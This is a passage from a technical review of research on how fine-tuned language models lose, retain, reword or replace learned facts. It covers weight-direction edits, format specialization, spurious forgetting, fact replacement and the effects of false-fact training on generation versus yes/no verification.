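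Questions to a pretrained model vary too much for a simple average over hidden states to work, so the researchers edited the weights instead. Singular value decomposition breaks the change in a weight matrix into separate directions, ordered by size. If the new facts all change the weights in the same way, the largest direction should contain much of that change. The researchers removed that direction from the change in each of 112 matrices. As a control, they instead removed a random direction of the same size. The table shows recall in percent.

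| New facts | Step | Old facts: as trained | Old facts: largest direction removed | Old facts: random direction removed | New facts: as trained | New facts: largest direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 28 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 38 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 73 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 55 | 100 | 66 |

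Removing the largest direction restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random one restored none. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, so it might have just returned the model to an earlier stage of training. To check this, the researchers compared edited and unedited models that recalled equally many new facts. At 34% recall of the new products, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited one 73%. No earlier stage of training scored as high on both.

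Without the edit, recall of the old facts recovered only when the new facts were about invented people, and then only in part. When they were about real products, recall of the old facts kept falling even after the model knew every new fact. Palit and colleagues think this is because the kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so the shared direction keeps helping the model choose among the new answers and training never removes the shift. An invented person's name is no clue to an employer. The two sets of facts also differ in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model, so this explanation needs more evidence.

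Research on model editing has found another case in which one change brings back many facts. Locate-and-edit methods replace a fact by altering a small set of weights. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) fitted a single mask that switches off some of these weight changes. It reversed more than 70% of the edits that had not been used to fit it. The mask contains no information about the original facts behind those edits, so the facts must have survived in the edited model.

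### Damage to individual facts

The common shift occurs only when the new answers are separate from the old ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied a case where old and new facts have the same set of answers. They taught a small Qwen model that invented places are in real countries, such as Bergadena in Greece, and then tested it on real cities that were not in the training data.

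Forgetting depended on how much the new names resembled real ones. After 10,000 new facts, names built from pieces of real place names lowered accuracy on the real cities by 10.3 percentage points. Random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee" lowered it by only 2.1 points, and mixtures of the two fell in between. After a million new facts, the drop was 39 points for the realistic names and at most 4 for the identifiers. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so the forgetting was not simply due to a lack of capacity.

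Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a formula much like the one for the common shift, in which a new fact affects an old one in proportion to the overlap of their keys. But they spread the new answers evenly over many countries, so the pushes towards particular answers should largely cancel, leaving the changes specific to each fact. Consistent with this, they found that the hidden states of the old facts changed position relative to one another rather than all shifting together.

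One of their results is harder to reconcile with the common shift. When they replaced the real countries with made-up labels, the new answers no longer overlapped with the old ones, which should have caused a collapse. Yet the drop after a million facts was about the same as before, 41 points for realistic names and 4 for identifiers. However, they measured the drop at the end of training, so they would have missed a collapse that had already reversed.

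A common shift also cannot explain all the damage from fine-tuning. Yang (2026), in *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, compared 14 pairs of models before and after further training. The trained models were worse at predicting ordinary web text, and Yang tried to repair this by adding a fixed bonus or penalty to each token's logit. The correction undid less than 10% of the damage. Adjusting the temperature as well raised this to at most 36%, but the same repair undid 29% of the damage in a model that Yang had damaged at random, which had no bias to correct. Yang used one correction for all text, while Palit and colleagues averaged over questions of the same kind, so these models could still have a shift that differs between kinds of question.

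Researchers who study image classifiers have used the same distinction between bias and real damage for years. A classifier that learns new classes tends to choose them too often. *Large Scale Incremental Learning* (2019) corrected this by adjusting the scores of all new classes with the same two numbers. *What Must Replay Preserve?* (2026) used a similar correction to test which kind of damage a change in training had caused. Dropping part of the training signal for recently learned classes lowered accuracy by 14.9 points before the correction and only 1.8 after it, so most of the damage was a bias. Scrambling the stored scores for older classes lowered accuracy by 4.3 points before the correction and 4.0 after it, so nearly all of that damage was real.

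### Twenty facts, one after another

Developers may also add facts one at a time. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) wrote twenty invented facts into Qwen3-4B in sequence, merging each change into the weights before starting on the next. One was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained the model on each fact either by repeating the same statement in two fixed formats or by using 24 varied examples, such as paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. The test questions asked the model to state or apply the fact, so they tested generation, and some also required reasoning.

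After the twentieth fact, a model trained on repeated statements correctly answered only 1% of the questions about the earlier facts, compared with 46% for a model trained on varied examples. On a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

Training on varied examples might make a fact more durable, or it might do less damage to facts the model has already learned. To find out, O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on one original fact and then on ten later ones. They varied the training on the original fact separately from the training on the later ones, and repeated this for 24 original facts. The table shows how many questions about the original fact the model still answered correctly.

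| Training on the ten later facts | Original fact: repeated statement | Original fact: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| Varied examples | 47.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the original fact by 37.6 points on average, while using them for the original fact itself made no clear difference. How well a fact survived therefore depended on the later training data, so a developer who wants to protect old facts should look at the new data first.

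This result would make sense if repeated statements caused a larger common shift. Twenty-four training steps on the same sentence push the weights in much the same direction, while the changes from varied examples partly cancel. O'Neill and colleagues found that the repeated sentence changed the weights more overall, and they caution that varied examples may have helped partly by keeping this change small. They did not measure hidden states, so the link to the common shift is a conjecture.

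The researchers also looked for traces of the facts that the model no longer produced. In the runs with repeated statements, the model failed every question about a fact in 54 cases, counting the same fact in two runs as two cases. For each case, they compared the log-probability of a sentence stating the fact before the model learned it, just afterwards, and after the twentieth fact. In the median case, 69% of the original gain remained at the end.

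Keeping 69% of the gain can still mean a large loss. Suppose learning a fact raised the log-probability of a sentence stating it from −60 to −10. With 69% of that gain left, the log-probability would be −25.5. The sentence would be about five million times less probable than just after the model learned the fact, though still far more probable than before.

This measure cannot replace a verification test either. The log-probability of a sentence is its loss with the sign reversed, and in Davidson and colleagues' experiments, the loss on old sentences kept rising while verification held fairly steady. Some of the remaining gain may also come from the general style of the invented facts, which later training would reinforce. Comparing each sentence with a false version in the same style, such as one that gives Zorvathine a different melting behavior, would show how much of the gain comes from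 the fact itself.

In the 54 cases, the model gave 327 wrong answers, and 225 of them (68.8%) contained content from a fact it had learned later. This is what we would expect from the logit example, in which new answers overtake old ones. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes a similar effect, called priming, in which newly learned text influences a model's responses in unrelated contexts.

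General damage to the model may have contributed. After training on twenty facts with varied examples, the model averaged 62.3% on a set of 100 math, exam and formatting questions, down from 81.0%. But with the relevant fact back in the prompt, it answered 77.4% of the questions that required using that fact, so it could still work with facts it could read. Both checks come from the runs with varied examples, so they do not rule out worse damage in the runs with repeated statements, which produced the 54 failures.

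### Whether the shift explains why verification survives

Neither Palit and colleagues nor O'Neill and colleagues ran a yes/no test, so the claim that the common shift explains why verification outlasts generation is an inference from their results.

The reasoning is that the shift favors the new answers, which compete with the right answer in a generation question but are not options in a yes/no question. The shift might still favor "True" or "False", but if it did so equally for every candidate, it would change only the model's yes-bias and leave d′ unchanged.

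The small Transformer's ranking of answers is the closest either study comes to a recognition result, and it allows a rough prediction. Each kind of fact had about 170 possible answers, or 85 in each half. If evidence is normally distributed, as assumed earlier, a model needs a d′ of about 3.6 to rank the right answer first among 85 in 86% of cases. An unbiased model with that d′ would answer about 96% of yes/no questions correctly when the foils come from the same half. If the collapse had instead come from a weaker memory, 12% recall among 170 answers would imply a d′ of about 1.4 and a verification score of about 76%. A yes/no test given when recall is lowest could distinguish these two explanations.

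The experiment in which Davidson and colleagues measured both scores meets some of the conditions for a common shift. The old answers were invented names, while the later training used Wikipedia sentences whose answers are real names. The subject of such a sentence often hints at the answer, which might keep the shift in place and explain why the researchers report a collapse in generation but no recovery. However, the Wikipedia facts are much more varied than a list of birthplaces, so the changes they cause may largely cancel out.

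A fact can survive in the hidden states in a form that the model cannot use. In one experiment in *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026), a network's ability to generate the names of classes it had learned earlier fell by 80 to 82 points. A newly trained probe, a simple classifier trained on the hidden states, could still separate those classes almost as well as in a normal run, but the probe from the normal run failed. A model has to use its own readout to answer yes or no, so this kind of damage could ruin verification as well as generation.

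A direct experiment would first train a model on invented birthplaces until it passed both tests. Researchers would then fine-tune one copy on new facts whose answers are separate from the old ones, and another on new facts that share the old answers. At each stage of this training, they would run the generation test and a yes/no test that takes its wrong answers from the other old facts. They would then remove the largest direction from the weight changes, or a random one for comparison, and run both tests again.

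If the common shift is responsible, generation should drop sharply in the copy with separate answers while d′ stays high, and removing the largest direction should restore generation without changing d′ much. The gap between generation and verification should be smaller in the copy with shared answers. If the gap is just as large there, or if d′ falls as far as would be expected from a weaker memory, the shift is not the main reason that verification survives. Adding some of the new answers as foils would show whether the model now accepts them too or only produces them.

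No one appears to have run this experiment. *Knowing but Not Saying* compares recognition with recall, but on different datasets, and acknowledges that this does not show that the two differ for the same facts. Davidson and colleagues call for research on the mechanisms behind the gap. Their published code already runs both tests throughout training, so the main addition would be the edit to the weights.

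## When the model knows the answer but words it wrongly

The common shift and the damage to individual facts both lower a generation score by making the model rank a wrong answer above the right one. The score can also fall when the model still ranks the right answer first, because later training has changed how it writes. If asked for the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease, the model might write "Hoibalbali, because this substance acts on...", and a grader that accepts only the bare name will mark it wrong. This failure doesn't show up in a yes/no or multiple-choice test, because the test sets the format of the answer.

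### Trivia questions after medical training

Haodong Chen and colleagues looked for this failure in *Knowing but Not Saying*. They fine-tuned three open models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical questions, using responses that give the correct option and then explain it. They then tested the models' general knowledge on TriviaQA and PopQA, where the model has to write the answer. The exact-match score counts a response only if the entire response is an accepted answer.

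Llama-3.1-8B, whose TriviaQA score fell from 65% to 44%, also fell from 19.3% to 11.6% in exact match on PopQA. But its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, rose slightly, from 71.5% to 72.2% in medical subjects and from 64.8% to 65.5% in the others.

These tests cover different facts, so Chen and colleagues also tested one set of TriviaQA facts in both formats. Exact match fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. At the point where the answer should begin, the right answer's first token was the model's top choice about as often as before fine-tuning. This suggests that many of the failed answers began correctly and went wrong later. In one example, the tuned model starts with the right token and then continues into an explanation, much like the responses in its medical training.

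The multiple-choice scores may have held up partly because the medical training was itself multiple choice. That training gave the models practice in the format, but it also taught them a habit that lowers their scores when they have to generate an answer. Later training on short-answer questions might have produced a smaller gap between the two scores.

Some multiple-choice scores also fell. On TruthfulQA, which sets true answers against common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 64.8% to 49.0% and Qwen2.5-3B from 58.7% to 45.9%, while Llama lost only 1.5 points. The Qwen models had been trained to follow instructions before the medical training and this version of Llama had not, so the medical training may have undone some of the Qwen models' instruction training.

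### How much was really lost

Chen and colleagues examined 300 TriviaQA questions that exact match scored as correct for the original model and wrong for the tuned model. In 232 of them (77.3%), the tuned model's response was too long or in the wrong format. The other 68 responses were wrong names, refusals and valid answers that exact match rejected for other reasons. A second language model gave the same label in 97.3% of cases.

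They then asked the same questions with four examples in the prompt, and the model recovered 270 of the 300 answers (90.0%). At least 38 of these were among the 68 cases that were not format failures. The examples show the model how to answer without giving it the answer, so a correct response here is stronger evidence that the fact survived than a correct multiple-choice response. However, it does not show whether the model had only worded its answer badly or needed help to find it.

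That leaves 30 of the 300 answers, or 10%. Exact match fell by 21 points, so if the sample is typical, the real loss is about two points. Counting all 68 as real losses gives about five points. Both figures would be higher if the tuned model also gained some answers that the original had missed, because the number of lost answers would then exceed the net fall.

These are facts from pretraining, and many of them probably appeared on the web in several wordings. The researchers also froze the original weights and trained only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights. A fact learned from ten sentences may be much easier to lose, especially if the later training can change every weight. The share of real losses among the invented facts could therefore be far larger than 10%.

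### Keeping the model close to the original

Chen and colleagues also propose a remedy, recall-anchored distillation. It adds a second kind of training material, 10,000 passages of Wikipedia-style text, from which they removed any that contained test questions or answers. On the medical questions, the program uses the ordinary loss, L(medical). On each passage, it runs the model twice. With the adapter switched off, the model gives its original next-token probabilities, q, and with the adapter on, it gives its current ones, p. The program compares them at each position using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

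d = Σ p(token) × log[p(token) / q(token)],

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree. It is large if the tuned model favors tokens that the original considered unlikely. The anchoring loss, L(anchor), is the average of d over the second part of each passage, with a cap of 5 at any position so that a few tokens cannot dominate. Training then minimizes

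L = L(medical) + 1.5 × L(anchor).

For comparison, the researchers tried replay, which trains on the same passages with the ordinary next-token loss. The table shows the results in percent.

| Model and test | Original | Medical training only | With replay | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 65.0 | 44.0 | 32.9 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | 19.3 | 11.6 | 3.4 | 15.2 |
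| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 33.0 | 23.3 | 16.1 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 64.8 | 49.0 | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, TriviaQA | 30.6 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, TruthfulQA | 58.7 | 45.9 | 45.0 | 54.9 |

On TriviaQA, anchoring recovered 36% of the loss in Llama and 27% in the smaller Qwen model, but only 4% in Qwen2.5-7B, which it helped mainly on TruthfulQA. On the medical questions, all three models scored within a point of ordinary fine-tuning. Varying the formula made little difference. For Llama, though, putting four examples in the prompt looks easier and more effective than anchoring.

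Replay did worse on TriviaQA than medical training alone in two of the three models. Replay teaches the model to write like the replayed passages, while anchoring only resists change. For example, suppose the original model gives "was" a probability of 0.6 and "became" 0.3, and the passage continues with "became". Replay has a loss of about 1.2 and pushes the probability of "became" towards 1. Anchoring has a loss of zero, so it leaves these probabilities unchanged.

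Encyclopedia prose also gives a model little practice at answering trivia questions in one or two words, so replay may have made the answers even longer. A second score, F1, supports this. It gives partial credit for shared words, so a correct one-word answer followed by eleven unnecessary words scores 0 on exact match but 0.15 on F1. In Llama, F1 on TriviaQA was 6 points above exact match originally, 13 after medical training, 15 with replay and 11 with anchoring.

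### Earlier work on changes of format and task

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, called this problem format specialization. They fine-tuned mT5, a model with 13 billion weights, to judge whether one sentence follows from another by answering "True" or "False". After 300 steps, 90% of its responses to trivia questions were also "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it also gave one of these two answers more than 99% of the time when it was supposed to translate English into German.

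Wang and colleagues found that the model learned the format first and the task itself later. They shuffled the training labels so that only the format was left to learn, then compared the gradient from the shuffled data with the gradient from the real data. At the first step, the two gradients pointed in almost the same direction. After 400 steps, they had little in common.

A model can also lose a format without learning a new one in its place. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning raised a model's math accuracy from 40.6% to 65.0%, but its score on questions that also set rules for the format fell from 50.1% to 21.3%.

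*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) proposes a broader explanation, in which a model infers from the prompt which task it faces, and fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the new data. The old ability is still there, and a different prompt can bring it back.

A wrong inference about the task can also cause real damage, as Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026) argue in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*. In their simplified model, one set of weights serves an old task and another serves a new one, but a share ε of the signal from the new task passes through the old task's weights. Training on the new task then changes the old task's weights ε/(1 − ε) times as much as the new task's. If earlier training on the old task has raised ε from 0.1 to 0.3, this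 ratio rises from 0.11 to 0.43. Wu and colleagues therefore train an earlier version of the model on the new material and add the resulting weight changes, scaled down, to the finished model. This preserved old abilities better than ordinary fine-tuning.

Zheng and colleagues, who introduced the term "spurious forgetting", tested whether the old knowledge survives. They trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then briefly trained copies of the model from different stages on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps answered nearly 100% correctly, and a copy from the end of training answered 96%. One person's birthday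 does not reveal another's, so the model must have kept the facts.

The answer format cannot explain this collapse, because the old and new questions had the same form. Spurious forgetting therefore includes more than bad wording, and the common shift is another possible cause.

Format is a more likely explanation for another result from Zheng and colleagues, who trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight tasks in turn, including classifying the tone of financial discussions. The model's accuracy on this task dropped to 0% after training on science questions and returned to 62% after the next task. Random guessing among the categories would sometimes be right, so the model was probably giving answers outside them when it scored 0%.

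In the biography experiment, freezing the lower layers of the network raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, and mixing in 20% of the old data raised it to 77%. Replaying the old questions worked because it gave the model practice at the task, which Llama did not get from the Wikipedia passages that failed to help it.

A follow-up, *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025), argues that the main thing the model loses is control over the first few tokens of its answer. This could explain a sudden collapse, but it fits less well with the trivia answers that began correctly and then ran on.

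How long a model keeps old knowledge depends on the later training. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on an artificial grammar and then on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing sequences with the deleted rules, but they could still interpret those rules in a prompt until they had received orders of magnitude more training. The time until they stopped producing the rules was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time until they could no longer interpret them was inversely proportional to its square.

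### Which failures can affect the invented facts

Davidson and colleagues ask the model to put its answer between tags, and their grading program searches that text for the right name. The table shows how some example responses would score if the right answer were Hoibalbali.

| Response between the tags | Exact match | Search for the name |
|---|---|---|
| Hoibalbali | Right | Right |
| Hoibalbali, a medicine that cures the disease | Wrong | Right |
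| Hoibalbali or penicillin | Wrong | Right |
| Hoibalbari | Wrong | Wrong |
| A herbal medicine | Wrong | Wrong |
| True | Wrong | Wrong |
| Nothing, with the name outside the tags | Wrong | Wrong |

Long answers therefore cannot lower this score, and hedged ones can raise it. The other failures remain possible, but two of them are unlikely to explain the collapse in generation. If the models had stopped using the tags, their verification scores would have collapsed too, because the verdict also has to be between tags. But accuracy on the verification questions about real diseases stayed close to its starting level. The models are also unlikely to have learned a habit of answering "True", because the later training consisted of Wikipedia sentences formatted as user messages and contained no model responses to imitate.

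A misspelled name or a vague description would affect only the generation test. The control question about penicillin would not reveal this problem, because the grader accepts any answer to it except Hoibalbali. Davidson and colleagues found similar accuracies when they used a language model as grader, but they compared the graders while the models were learning the facts, so their result does not rule out the problem during the later training.

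A language model can also misgrade an answer because of the answer's format. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a software bug put a stray marker in front of correct answers, and the grading model marked them wrong. After the researchers fixed the bug, an apparent loss from fine-tuning turned into a gain.

A researcher could check for wording failures by reading the failed responses from the later training and asking the same questions again with four examples about real facts. If the model still answers with other cures, such as penicillin, its wording is not the problem. Most of the wrong answers that O'Neill and colleagues collected contained content from later facts, so wording was not the problem in those either.

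## When a fact is replaced and the model affirms both versions

In most of the experiments so far, the later training was unrelated to the old facts. But developers often train a model further because an answer has changed, for instance when a company appoints a new chief executive. The model should then give the new answer and reject the old one.

Davidson and colleagues tested this with the same eight models. Once a model had learned the invented facts, they rewrote every training sentence to give a different answer and continued training on the rewritten sentences alone, at half the earlier step size. The models began producing the new answers and almost stopped producing the old ones. On yes/no questions, they accepted the new answers but still accepted the old ones. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state.

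### Why the old answer survives

Suppose the rewritten sentences say that a drug called Velmorin, not Hoibalbali, cures Blue Striped Axzazari. After the words "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is", the two names compete, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's logit is

p − 1 for the token that comes next in the sentence, and p for every other token,

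where p is the token's current probability. Each training step therefore raises the logit of Velmorin's first token and lowers that of Hoibalbali's in proportion to its probability. At a probability of 0.9 the downward push is strong, but at 0.01 it is 90 times weaker. Training all but stops suppressing the old name once the model has become unlikely to write it.

The rewritten sentences do not affect the model's verdict on Hoibalbali in the same way. They never mention Hoibalbali, so they neither deny that it is the cure nor train the model to predict what follows its name. If the original sentences taught the model to get from Hoibalbali to the disease, a verification question can still use that link, which does not conflict with a second link from Velmorin to the same disease.

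The simple account, in which generation and verification use the same memory strength but make different decisions, gives the same result. If the strength is 5 for Velmorin and 4 for Hoibalbali, and the threshold for a yes is 2, the model writes Velmorin because it is the stronger candidate. It accepts both when asked to verify them, because each is compared with the threshold separately.

Davidson and colleagues also attribute the result to the lack of any training text that invalidates the old fact. They expect the same problem in practice, since new information rarely comes with an explicit statement that the old information is no longer true.

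### What a yes to the old answer means

For some facts, accepting both answers can be correct. Two drugs can cure the same disease, so a careful reader of all the training sentences could say yes to both. The two answers contradict each other only if the relation allows a single answer, as with a country's capital, and even then the old answer may have been right earlier.

A yes may therefore show only that the model once learned the pairing, not that it now treats the pairing as true. It might show even less, since the foils again involved only real diseases and a model might accept any cure it was trained on as a cure for Blue Striped Axzazari. Three further kinds of question would help separate these possibilities, and the table shows the responses to expect for a relation with one right answer at a time.

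| Question | Model has learned which answer is current | Model has kept both answers but not their order | Model accepts any trained name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the old answer right? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is the new answer right? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is an answer trained only for another fact right? | No | No | Yes |
| Old or new: which is right now? | New | Either | Either |
| Old or new: which was right before the change? | Old | Same choice as for "now" | Same choice as for "now" |

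The last two questions need to be asked together. A model might choose the new answer because it learned that answer more recently and more strongly, without having learned that it replaced the old one. It would then choose the new answer for the earlier date too. Dated questions are fair only if the training sentences also contain dates, which the example sentences about Hoibalbali do not. Including a foil that never appeared in training would also test whether the model says yes to everything.

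### Choosing between the old fact and the new one

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, gave models a forced choice of this kind. They invented a change to one fact about each of 1,000 real people, companies and other subjects. They kept only cases in which the models initially called the old fact true and the new one false. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B once on a collection of news articles, including five invented articles about each change.

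In the test, the model had to pick the up-to-date statement from four options: the new fact, the old fact and two other false statements. The table shows how often it chose the new fact and how often it chose the old one, in percent.

| Training | Llama: new fact | Llama: old fact | Mistral: new fact | Mistral: old fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 93.0 | 2.9 | 90.7 |
| Articles | 5.7 | 83.6 | 4.3 | 84.3 |
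| Articles and rewritten versions, recall before answering | 19.7 | 66.1 | 40.4 | 41.4 |
| Articles after the model's own text, recall before answering | 45.1 | 45.4 | 34.5 | 57.8 |

In the last row, Li and Goyal began each article with a passage the model had written about the subject, so that the model would connect the new fact with what it already knew. In "recall before answering", the model wrote down what it remembered about the subject and then chose an answer.

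The models preferred the old fact under every kind of training, partly because they learned the new facts poorly. After plain training on the articles, both models picked the new fact at most 20% of the time, even when the old fact was not an option. But poor learning cannot be the only reason. With the training method in the last row, Mistral picked the new fact 71.0% of the time when the other options were all unrelated to the old fact, but 34.5% of the time when the old fact was one of them, so in many cases it could recognize the new fact but ranked the old one higher.

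The training data for these models probably included the old facts many times in pretraining and the new ones in only five articles. In the experiment with invented cures, both answers appeared in the same number of training sentences, and the model generated the new one more often. It might well also pick the new answer if forced to choose between the two.

### Songs that held the same chart position

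Davidson and colleagues used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly ranking of songs in the United States, to look for a multi-verse state in commercial models. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a given song held a given rank in a given week. Some of the incorrect songs came at random from the top ten, and others held the same rank one, three or five weeks before or after.

The models rejected songs that had held the rank in a neighboring week less often than random songs. The difference was largest for songs one week away and shrank as the gap approached five weeks. In a logistic regression on 14,950 questions per model, the odds of a correct rejection were lower for songs from neighboring weeks than for random songs, by 42% for GPT 5.4 and 37% for Gemini 3 Flash. At those odds, a model that rejects 80% of random songs would reject about 70% of songs from neighboring weeks.

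The models made these errors even though the questions included dates. Each chart entry remains true of its own week, so a model that accepts last week's song may simply have misdated it. Misdating fits Gemini 3 Flash well, because its errors were about equally common for songs from earlier and later weeks, and a song that reaches the rank a week later is not an outdated answer. GPT 5.4 made more errors with songs from earlier weeks, as one would expect if it still retained replaced answers.

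The random songs were also easier to reject because a song that is third one week is usually close to third the next, while a random song from the top ten may be several places away. A model with only a rough memory of each song's position would therefore show part of the difference. Using random songs that were as close to the rank in question as the previous song, but had not recently held it, would remove this advantage.

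### False capitals

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, replaced facts that models know very well. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", 1,000 per country, and trained matching copies on the true statements.

Their direct test compares the probabilities of the true and the false capital after an opening such as "The capital of France is". The other test is a game with eight city cards. The model answers seven yes/no questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the answers. The table gives results for four of the models, in percent.

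| Model | Direct test: false capital preferred after false training | Game: false capital after true training | Game: false capital after false training | Game: true capital after true training | Game: true capital after false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
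| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |

After training on false capitals, Llama-3.1-8B almost always preferred the false capital as the next words of a sentence, yet its yes/no answers still led to the true capital in 88.4% of games. With the invented cures, yes/no questions also still drew out the old answer after statements had switched to the new one, but here the old answer was usually chosen over the new one. The game does not show whether the models would also have accepted the false capital if asked about it alone.

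Wording may explain much of this, because the direct test used nearly the same words as the false training sentences and the yes/no questions did not. A model could have learned to continue a few phrases with "Berlin" while its broader knowledge about Paris barely changed.

### Facts edited directly in the weights

A model may still retain an old fact even if it always picks the new answer over the old one in a forced choice. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, the edited models gave the old answer a higher probability than the new one in at most 7.2% of cases. Yet after a single mask switched off between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in the edited layer, the model's top prediction again matched the original model's in 60% to 78% of new cases.

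The researchers found that the edits drown out the old fact because the edited layer sends an unusually strong signal and later layers give it too much attention. In GPT-2 XL, an older model, the average probability of the answer was 0.045 for original facts and 0.87 for edited ones. The study did not include yes/no questions, so it does not show whether the edited models would still have accepted the old answers. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes many more weights and may suppress old facts in some other way.

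Old answers sometimes come back in generation without any such intervention. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) measured how often Qwen3-4B still gave the outdated answer to reworded questions after a single update. The rate was 3.6% to 9.8% after fine-tuning with LoRA adapters, depending on the dataset, and 5.5% to 8.6% after a direct edit of the weights. Some edited models give the new answer first and then revert to the old one, so graders need to check for both. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) therefore counts an edit as successful only if the old answer appears nowhere in the response.

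### Implanted facts under several kinds of question

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how far a false fact spreads when a model learns it from many varied documents. Another language model wrote articles, textbook passages and other texts set in a world where the fact was true. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They did this separately for 24 false facts, from plausible news to a law of gravity that contradicts physics.

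Researchers asked the fine-tuned models open questions, set tasks in which the false fact mattered indirectly, and had a second model argue against it over four turns. They also told the models that their training had included something false and that they should answer from first principles. For most kinds of fact, the models kept to the false version in all these tests. Direct edits to the weights did poorly and often implanted only one aspect of a fact.

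For the most implausible facts, the results depended on the question. A model trained to treat gravity as following an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. The model still used the old fact to judge the text, even though it used the new one to generate answers. A request to look for errors suggests that there are some, so a plain "Is this right?" might not have revealed the conflict.

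Disputing a model's answer can also reveal that it affirms a fact only shallowly. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to adopt whatever facts their instructions contained. This worked better than stating the facts to a model without that training, but the trained models still gave way when someone disputed the facts over several turns. For a replaced fact, a researcher could object after each yes and record whether the old or the new answer holds up better.

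### Corrections and denials

If the model still affirms the old answer because nothing contradicts it, the obvious remedy is to train the model on text that contradicts that answer. A correction can state the right answer or deny the wrong one.

Tian and Rizoiu tried the first kind of correction on one model that had learned false capitals in place of the true ones. After 2,048 training updates on true statements, the model preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons. But its yes/no answers had become almost useless. It answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions for which that was right and to 49.0% of the others, a d′ of about 0.03. It found the true capital in 10.8% of games, where chance is 12.5%. After the same correction, a copy that had never learned the false capitals found it in 88.4% of games.

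When the true and false capitals were in the same group of four cities, the corrected model answered only 39.1% of questions correctly, compared with 86.1% for the other copy. A model that accepts both capitals should do well on these questions, so the corrected model was not simply affirming both. The choice of false answers may have contributed to the low accuracy, because each was the true capital of another country in the set. The correction did much less harm in a second version of the experiment, where the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them. There, it lowered game accuracy from 88.8% to 82.7%.

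Training a model on a denial will strengthen the link it should cancel unless the model learns that "not" reverses the meaning. The sentence "The cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is not Hoibalbali" contains both names, and training on it raises the probability of Hoibalbali after almost the same words as in the original statement.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found this kind of failure in models with directly edited weights. The researchers made some edits with a positive statement and others with a negated one, then asked questions with the opposite meaning. The models still tended to give the answer named in the edit. For example, a model edited with the statement that someone's language is not English could answer "English". These editing methods are designed to make the model produce a chosen word, so fine-tuning on whole passages that explain a retraction may work better.

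Models also have trouble with negation in questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), they gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37% to 71% of cases. For example, they might answer "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?". A question like "Which drug is no longer the cure?" would therefore be a poor test of whether a retraction had worked.

A better test would divide the replaced facts into three groups. For the first group, the training data would contain only the new answers. For the second, it would also contain denials of the old answers, and for the third, dated accounts of the change, such as "Doctors used Hoibalbali until 2025, when Velmorin replaced it." If retractions work, the model should reject the old answers more often in the second and third groups than in the first. It should also still accept facts that nobody has retracted,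 because otherwise it may only have learned to reject statements more often.

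## What each result shows about stored knowledge

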